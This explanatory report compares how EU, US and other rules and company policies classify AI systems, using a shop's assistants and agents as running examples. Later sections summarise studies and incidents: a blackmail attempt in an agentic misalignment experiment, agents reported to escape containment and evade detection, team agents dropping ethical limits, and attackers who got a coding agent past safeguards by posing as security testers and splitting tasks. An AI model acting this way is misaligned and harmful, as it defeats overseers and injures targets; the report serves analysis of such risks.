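Under the Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation are evidence of this purpose. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

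Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices. The second covers particular uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, the listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

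The shop could copy configuration A, replace the help pages with job descriptions and have staff paste in applications, so that the assistant recommends whom to interview. Like A, this hiring version would have no tools or long-term memory, and a person would direct every step. Unlike A's purpose, however, hiring is on the Act's list. For A, the Act requires little more than making sure visitors know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

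As with the loan system discussed earlier, the concern is bias that affects many people without their noticing.

Narrowing the task further can lower the risk class again. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural step or prepares material for a person to assess. An assistant that only sorted applications by vacancy might qualify, as long as its provider documented why. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate how well people would work, so the version that recommends candidates would almost certainly remain high-risk.

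Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test accuracy and security. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

### How a user of a general system becomes its provider

Article 25 of the Act prevents companies from avoiding these duties by starting with someone else's general-purpose product. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

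- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

If the shop's developer builds the hiring version through an API, the shop is its provider even without Article 25, because it has developed a system and put it into service. Article 25 matters more when the shop adapts a finished product, for example when a manager writes a skill that has a general assistant score applications against a job description. Even if the skill is only a page of text, it gives the assistant a high-risk purpose, and the shop could then have a provider's duties.

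The company that made the assistant would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would normally have to give the shop the information and technical access needed to comply, but it wouldn't have to hand over the documentation if it had clearly said that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A shop therefore has good reason to read the product's terms before writing the skill.

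The classification is less clear when an employee pastes applications into an ordinary chat window and asks for the best five. The use is the same, but nobody has written new instructions or documentation that would show a new intended purpose. A company can avoid the question by forbidding the practice or treating it as high-risk.

### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and moved several of its dates. The law firm Cooley reports that the Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, just before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The table lists the main dates from the European Parliament's summary.

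| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans added by the Omnibus; for generative systems already on the market before August, the duty to mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
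| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Configuration A must therefore already identify itself as an AI. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, points out that the extra time for marking content didn't apply to systems that interact directly with people.

The hiring version is on the high-risk list today, but the main duties for systems on that list don't start for another year. If the shop launches it before then, these rules may not apply until its design changes significantly. Relying on this would be unwise, since laws on discrimination and data protection already apply, and replacing the base model might count as a significant change.

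The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management.

### Medical software and companion chatbots

US law also classifies medical software by purpose. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices in three classes according to risk. A general assistant that makes no medical claims is usually not a device, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. The same model would be a device if a company sold it to check whether moles are cancerous.

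The FDA can consider advertisements and other statements, as well as the label, as evidence of a maker's intent, so a "not medical advice" disclaimer may not help a company that promises a diagnosis in its advertisements.

Congress has excluded some health software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative software and tools that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. It also excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. That last exclusion doesn't cover advice to patients, so software that is exempt when it advises a doctor might be a medical device if it gives the same recommendation to a patient.

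A small change of purpose could change how the medicine chatbot discussed earlier is classified. It might well fall outside the definition if its maker offered it only for searching official leaflets, but it would very likely be a device if offered for choosing a drug for a patient's symptoms, even with the same model and still no tools.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and classifies systems by both capability and purpose. It covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of" meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations and certain other practical purposes. Configuration A's narrow purpose therefore exempts it, but the law might cover the same model in an unrestricted chat product with long-term memory.

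Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue the operator.

### Capability in the EU AI Act

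The Act's model rules cover general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which are roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the number of operations is:

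Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) would take about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, well below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

Compute is easy to estimate before a model is released but is an imperfect guide to capability, because better training methods can produce a stronger model with fewer operations. The Act allows for this by letting a provider argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities despite its size, and by letting the European Commission designate a smaller model. The criteria for designation include the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

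Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to the company that made the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Writing a system prompt uses no training compute, so the shop has no duties as a model provider for any of its configurations.

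This approach has a clear advantage over classification by purpose, because people who want to misuse a model ignore its intended purpose and may need only a sentence to change it. The model's developer is also the only party that can change its training. But model rules treat A and D the same when both use the same model. If A ran on the 400-billion-parameter model and D on the 8-billion one, the stricter model rules would apply only to the model behind A, although D could empty the shop's accounts.

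### Tools and autonomy in the Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, partly fixes this. Its safety and security chapter explains how providers can meet the systemic-risk duties and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

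The chapter also lists sources of risk for providers to consider. Some are capabilities of the model, such as planning over long periods, acting autonomously and using tools. Others depend on how people deploy it, including which tools and other AI systems it can reach, how much human oversight it has, how many people use it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

A provider following the Code should therefore consider what its model could do inside a product like D, even if it first tested the model in a plain chat. This is sound, because models in the experiments refused requests in chat but carried them out when given tools. But the provider can only consider products in general. It doesn't know that one shop gave its agent an administrator's login, and the Code doesn't require the shop to assess the consequences.

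The Code also has less legal force than an official standard. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Commission presents the two as comparable tools for compliance, but following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a standard does. By October 2026, the Commission hadn't asked for standards for general-purpose models.

### Company safety policies

Several AI companies have written their own policies for dangerous capabilities. These policies set thresholds, such as a model's ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The companies test each new model against the thresholds and require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability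 also needed them during development.

These policies change often. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each capability level to required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic revised the policy substantially in February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, so an assessor who relies on it should check which version is current. GovAI notes that these policies have provided a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

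The thresholds mostly apply to models, but companies adjust the safeguards to the product and its users. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT agent, which combined a model with a browser and other tools. The company did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product met the threshold.

Anthropic adjusted one model for different users with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 9 November, describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for the previous version calls Fable and Mythos "two configurations" of one model.

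When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model often answers it instead. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

The safeguards seem to make little difference on most work. In a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. A vetted laboratory that regularly works with pathogens would presumably notice a much larger difference.

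For the shop, Fable's safeguards restrict the subjects it can work on rather than how autonomously it can act. Anthropic describes Fable as its strongest lead agent, able to work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand helper agents. Configuration D could run on Fable without special approval. The safeguards would make it harder to use D to attack someone's computer system, but they wouldn't stop D from ordering 500 unwanted coats.

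If D asks about suspicious logins to the shop's accounts, a safeguard might treat the question as a cybersecurity request and fall back to an older model in the middle of a task. The assessor's record should therefore name both models, and the developer should test D with each. Like the screening models discussed earlier, the safeguard reduces misuse but isn't an enforced limit.

### Guidance on the configured system

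Two official documents from 2026 cover agents as organisations set them up. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework designed specifically for agents that plan and act autonomously. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

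The framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks before launch, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The first part covers both purpose and configuration. A company should consider the agent's field and how sensitive its data is, as well as whether the agent can make changes or only read, whether its changes are reversible, and how autonomous it is. The company should then restrict the agent's tools and permissions to what the task needs. An assessor who has filled in the record for A to D already has most of the information needed for this assessment.

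*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is guidance from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It says an agent's risks can vary greatly with its permissions and the actions it is allowed to take. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

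The agencies recommend giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, expanding both in stages, and reducing them after failures. They say that high-impact actions should require a person's approval, and that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, because an agent that made this decision could skip the approval. They also recommend considering whether a company needs an agent at all, since dropping a repetitive, low-value task may be safer than automating it.

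One of its invented scenarios closely resembles D. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's powers, including approving payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account. In a second scenario, an agent that sorts customer-support requests lets an attacker reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

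The guidance doesn't provide a scale for judging whether a task is "low-risk", so two assessors could disagree. An organisation needs something like ARC or the expected-harm sum to decide which tasks qualify. The guidance is also about cybersecurity, so a hiring assistant that is secure but biased could satisfy it.

### The shop under each approach

| Approach | A | Hiring version of A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
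| EU rules by purpose | Not high-risk; must identify itself as an AI | High-risk; main duties from December 2027 | Not high-risk unless its purpose includes a listed use |
| EU rules for models | Depends on the base model | The same as A | The same as A |
| Company safety policies | Safeguards follow the model and type of access | The same as A | Usually the same, though a company may add safeguards for agents |
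| Singapore's framework | Probably not an agent | Probably not an agent, though hiring is sensitive | An agent with broad powers and high autonomy |
| The agencies' guidance | Not an agent in its terms | Not an agent in its terms | Contrary to its advice on access and approval |

The hiring version is the riskiest of the three by purpose, and D is the riskiest by configuration. The model rules don't distinguish between them. These classifications measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The hiring version needs checks for bias and a way for applicants to challenge a decision, while D needs fewer permissions and more approvals. Meeting one set of requirements doesn't mean that a shop has met the other.

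### Where open-ended agents fit badly

Classification by purpose works best when a system's purpose is settled before anyone uses it. D's owner has asked it to run the shop's daily operations, a purpose that isn't on the EU's list. If the owner then told it to make sure the warehouse had enough packers for Christmas, D could post an advertisement, read the emailed applications and send the owner a shortlist. It would be doing the same work as the hiring version, although nobody had set it up for hiring and no document described that use.

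The Act doesn't make clear whether or when the system's intended purpose changed. The owner's instruction mentioned staffing but not selecting candidates, which D chose as a means. A purpose as broad as "daily operations" arguably always included recruitment, which would make D high-risk from the start. On a narrower reading, the purpose changed with the Christmas instruction. Either way, the owner might learn that D was high-risk only after it had rejected candidates.

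The owner could instruct D in writing not to assess job applicants. That would help to establish the intended purpose, but D's tools would still allow the work because this is only an instructed limit. An enforced limit is difficult to set because applications can arrive in the same inbox as suppliers' invoices. The owner could direct applications to an address that D can't read, block recruitment websites, and require approval for every message to someone who isn't already a customer or supplier. The agencies' guidance recommends controls of this kind to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from taking on riskier ones without a person's approval.

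A more common problem may be that D never does anything on the list. It could then spend the shop's money, delete its files and email its customers for years without ever falling under the Act's high-risk rules on logs, testing and human oversight. Under other laws, a customer could still sue over a false promise, as Moffatt did, and a data protection authority could investigate a leak. But those laws mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, which leaves the owner to decide beforehand how much D may do without approval.

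## Whether narrow assistants matter for catastrophic risk

A bad failure of configuration D could ruin the shop. Researchers who study *catastrophic risk* worry about far larger harms, such as an attack that kills a great many people, or AI systems that humans can no longer control. Configuration A could hardly cause anything like this by itself. But companies run many thousands of assistants on a few base models, and some researchers once hoped that limiting AI to advisory jobs would prevent most of the danger.

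### The proposal to build tools instead of agents

Karnofsky (2012) made an early and influential version of this proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an assessment of a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but lets the driver decide whether to take it. In this debate, a "tool" means a whole AI system that only advises, not a function that a model can call.

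Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. On this account, a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because no step in the program aims at a result in the world.

Karnofsky thought developers could run almost any software as a tool, and that a very capable tool could help people work out how to make agents safe. One objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety research too, so stopping them would require security measures.

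Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, replied that showing someone a plan is easy to describe in English, but a developer still has to specify how the program chooses what to tell the user. If it picks the explanation with the best predicted outcome, it may pick a misleading one, because people act on what they read. Users also can't check every plan. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. Plenty of software also acts without asking permission. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, for example, because drivers don't want to approve each change.

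Each of them was partly right about what followed. In the shop's systems, the base model proposes actions and ordinary software carries them out, so a developer can leave out that software and get something like A. But language models don't display the clear list of scored options that Karnofsky imagined. Leaving the decision to a person also gives little protection when that person can't check the advice, as Moffatt's case against Air Canada showed.

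### Whether tools turn into agents

In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a world that used AI only as tools wouldn't last, for two reasons. The first is economic. Suppose D only drafted purchase orders, and the owner spent two minutes checking each of 200 drafts a day. The checking would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, almost a full working day, and a competitor who let the agent place its own orders would save that time.

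The second reason is that agents should give better answers than tools. An agent can choose what to read, which calculation to run and when to stop, whereas a tool has to work with what it receives. Coding agents, for example, can run a program, see it fail and try again.

Stein's data can be used to test the economic argument. In the study of public agent tools, Stein also tracked downloads of the MCP servers that supply them, from the protocol's launch in November 2024 to February 2026.

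| Share of tool downloads | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, counting only servers from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |

Most of the growth in action tools came from general-purpose ones that operate a browser or a whole computer. Tools that only read data mostly stayed narrow, and 95% of their downloads were of tools that work in constrained environments. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

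This is the direction Gwern predicted, but download counts are a rough measure of use. Somebody may install a server whose tools no agent ever calls, and a developer who sets up a new virtual machine may download the same server again. Stein also had to count each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Each download of a browser server with 20 action tools therefore adds 20 to the total, while a download of a server with one search tool adds one, even if an agent uses it all day.

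The data also leave out a great deal. Stein could match downloads to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and the counts miss private tools, many remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chat products. They wouldn't include the shop's own lookup and refund tools, and A has no tools to count. Stein warns that the download counts may mostly show what developers are trying out.

The figures support the limited conclusion that developers who give tools to models increasingly choose tools that act. They don't show that agents are replacing narrow assistants. Total downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so downloads of reading tools also grew enormously, though more slowly. The figures can't test Gwern's second argument, because they don't measure how good any system's answers are.

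### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a future in which nobody needs a single all-purpose agent. Companies would develop many AI services, each for a bounded task, and some would develop new services. Together, the services could provide everything people might want from a superintelligent agent. Agents would still exist as products with particular jobs.

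Drexler used translation to argue that a system can have broad knowledge and still behave in a bounded way. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but each job begins with one text and ends with another, and requires no long-term plans, extra resources or protection against being switched off. Drexler also thought developers would have remarkably little incentive to build risky agents that redesign themselves, since services could supply the same benefits.

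Much of this describes the present quite well. One language model can translate, summarise and answer a shop's customers, and AI now helps build tools for AI. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. But the boundaries are weaker than the translation example suggests. A is narrow because of its configuration, and anyone who removes the configuration has a general model again. Companies also sell general agents alongside bounded services, so there is demand for both.

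The services also have to work well together. Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior as a subject for further study. Recent experiments with teams of agents point to a more ordinary problem, that nobody oversees the system as a whole.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals and worse at following ethical standards. Agents that worked on a small part of a problem tended to drop ethical limits that applied to the whole problem.

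Srinivasan and colleagues then investigated the cause, using the sepsis task described earlier and other tasks. Across five Claude models, programs built by single agents caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than programs built by teams. They recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Once they took these three behaviors into account, the difference fell to about 4 points.

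They also tried many ways of reorganising the team. The table shows the results for the sepsis task.

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| A safety lead with authority over the whole system, plus a written safety specification | Closed it reliably |
| The safety lead alone | Closed it for three models, uneven for two |
| The written specification alone | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
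| A group chat | Partial improvement for two models |
| Agents reviewing one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems | Didn't close it |
| Telling every agent that it is personally responsible for safety | Didn't close it |

The last two results are the most useful in practice because they concern remedies a sensible manager might try first. The specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious about their own parts, since it didn't lead them to test the whole program more often.

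The explanation is less convincing for the second software task, a program that recommends news articles. The teams' programs again did worse, scoring 3 to 17 points lower at keeping out misinformation, but the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The tasks also set safety against cost or popularity, and no solution could satisfy both, so the results measure which goal a team gave up. The gap might be smaller in work without such a conflict, and other companies' models might behave differently.

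These teams shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user while drawing on the same resource. It compared them with a single agent that served everyone. The first two rows of the table show how much of the best possible value each arrangement achieved. The third shows how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient they displaced.

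| Task | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a research group's AI budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, which involved group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

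The causes varied by task. With the research budget, many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. With the group orders, messages often arrived too late. Someone sent the request to the agent placing the order at least 94% of the time, but the request was in that agent's input when it placed the order only 47% to 67% of the time.

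The remedies varied too. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams succeeded 46% of the time with no changes, and hardly more often when only a lead agent could place the order. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, well above the single agent's.

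These failures are missed appointments and wasted computing time, which are far from catastrophic. But they weaken the case for relying on bounded services for safety, because testing each service separately wouldn't have revealed them. A single agent handling all the shop's customers might resolve their competing requests better, but it would need access to everyone's orders, which B's server prevents.

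### An AI that predicts instead of acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea of AI without agency and proposes a design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The researchers would train the system to explain the world, whereas current models learn largely by imitating people and trying to please them.

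This design addresses Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice. Someone who reads a forecast may act on it and make it come true, as when a predicted election result changes how people vote. The researchers suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or can't affect events. The system then couldn't improve its accuracy by influencing people.

Scientist AI could help with research and also check what agents do. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the risk was too high. Suppose the agent proposed a payment and the system estimated a 2% chance that it would lose $100,000. The expected loss would be $2,000, so the software would block the payment if the owner had set the limit on expected loss at $500.

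Yoshua Bengio has since founded LawZero, a Montreal organisation that aims to develop a different kind of AI from the leading companies' systems. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million in donations. By July 2026, it had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that watches other models and blocks them when necessary, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026).

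A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, depends on its assumptions and can't by itself establish that the system would predict harm accurately enough to be useful. A check that predicts harm would also stop only actions submitted to it. The owner of D could choose to install one, but someone who wanted to use an agent for an attack would leave it out.

### One model behind many products

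The expected-harm sum used earlier considers one product at a time, so it can't show whether many products will fail together. Suppose 1,000 shops run assistants like A, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about 10 shops will have one each year, and more than 30 is extremely unlikely. If every failure comes from a fault in the base model they share, all 1,000 shops fail together in about one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. The average is 10 failures a year in both cases, but only the second can overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

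For shops, even the bad year would mostly mean refunds and apologies, but errors in medical advice could do much more harm. Suppose assistants on one model handle a million conversations about medicines every day, and one in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, or 10 injuries a day. If a faulty update raised the rate to one in 1,000, there would be 1,000 injuries a day, or 7,000 if nobody noticed for a week. The assistants could cause these injuries without using any tools. Providers can replace the model behind a product automatically, so the fault could reach every assistant before its developers had tested the new model.

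Stein describes a similar danger for agents. If agents in financial systems or critical infrastructure have tools for high-stakes actions, a bad update to a widely used model could cause failures across those systems at the same time. Stein also says the broader structural risks of deploying agents at scale are still mostly theoretical.

Correlated choices can also cause trouble when no single choice is a mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could each send a request to service A or service B, or wait. A group completed all eight possible jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. For two of the models, the overall share of agents choosing each service was about the same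 in both cases, so the difference came from how the choices were spread within each group.

Products that share a model can still fail in different ways. In Lei and colleagues' tests, assistants running on the same model differed widely in how often they refused off-topic questions. Differences in instructions, reference files and users will stop some faults from spreading. Developers can reduce the risk further by keeping the old version of a model available and moving only some users to the new one at first, which matters much more for a hospital than for a shop.

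### The same model in other hands

A narrow assistant's configuration restricts that assistant but not other uses of the same model. If the model is open-weight, another person can download it, write a different system prompt, give it any tools they like, and retrain it to refuse less. If the model is closed, they can usually pay for API access, but the provider's safeguards still apply.

This is a good reason to worry about releasing a dangerous model, but a weak reason to worry about A. If anyone can already get the model, the shop gives an attacker nothing new by putting it in a chat window. The exception is a model that isn't otherwise public. Suppose a laboratory with approved access to a less restricted model put it on its public website only to answer questions about opening hours. A stranger who got past the system prompt could then use abilities that the approval process was meant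 to restrict.

The abilities that matter most here may need no tools at all. A model could help someone plan an attack just by answering questions well, which is why companies' capability thresholds cover help with biological weapons. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people a year seriously attempt an attack that would kill a million people, and a model's advice raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The extra expected harm is:

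100 × (2/100,000 − 1/100,000) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The important quantity is the difference between the two probabilities, which is the risk this product adds. It would be zero if the same people could get equally good advice from a textbook or another model. The result also depends on the safeguards trained into the model or added by its provider. A system prompt about shoes wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since many custom GPTs with harmless purposes wrote malicious code when researchers asked them to.

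### What narrow assistants lack

The case against worrying about narrow assistants is strongest for loss of control. To escape human control, an AI system would have to keep running when people wanted to stop it, gain access to other computers or money, and pursue a plan over time. A has no tools, and its text disappears when the conversation ends. It could still give a visitor bad advice, but every further step would depend on that person.

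Bengio and colleagues discuss three ways to limit an AI system itself, which are to narrow its knowledge, restrict its actions, or limit how far ahead it plans. A has the second and third limits but not the first, because its base model contains knowledge of far more than shops. The limits on action and planning make A unlikely to become a system that escapes control. They protect much less against a malicious user, who can plan and act without A and needs only its knowledge.

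The worst agent incidents so far have involved abilities that narrow assistants lack. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment, a model needed an email account to attempt blackmail. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents in 2026 that escaped containment, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. An assistant that can only reply to its user could do none of this without much human help.

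A 2025 espionage campaign shows what general agents can add to deliberate misuse. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The attackers had told Claude that the operation was legitimate security testing and divided it into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

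A chat assistant might have explained some of the same techniques, but the attackers would have had to carry out every step themselves, so they would probably have reached fewer targets or needed a larger team. The campaign is therefore good evidence that misuse is easier to scale when an AI can take actions and work autonomously. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the attackers aimed to steal information and most of their attempts failed.

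The way the attackers divided the work also shows that judging tasks one at a time can miss harm. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* uses the campaign as an example of how safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole. Someone could likewise spread a harmful project across several narrow assistants, asking each for one innocent-looking piece. No assistant would have enough information to refuse, and no shop would see anything alarming in its logs. The person would still have to put the pieces together and act on them, which takes time and skill that a general agent could supply.
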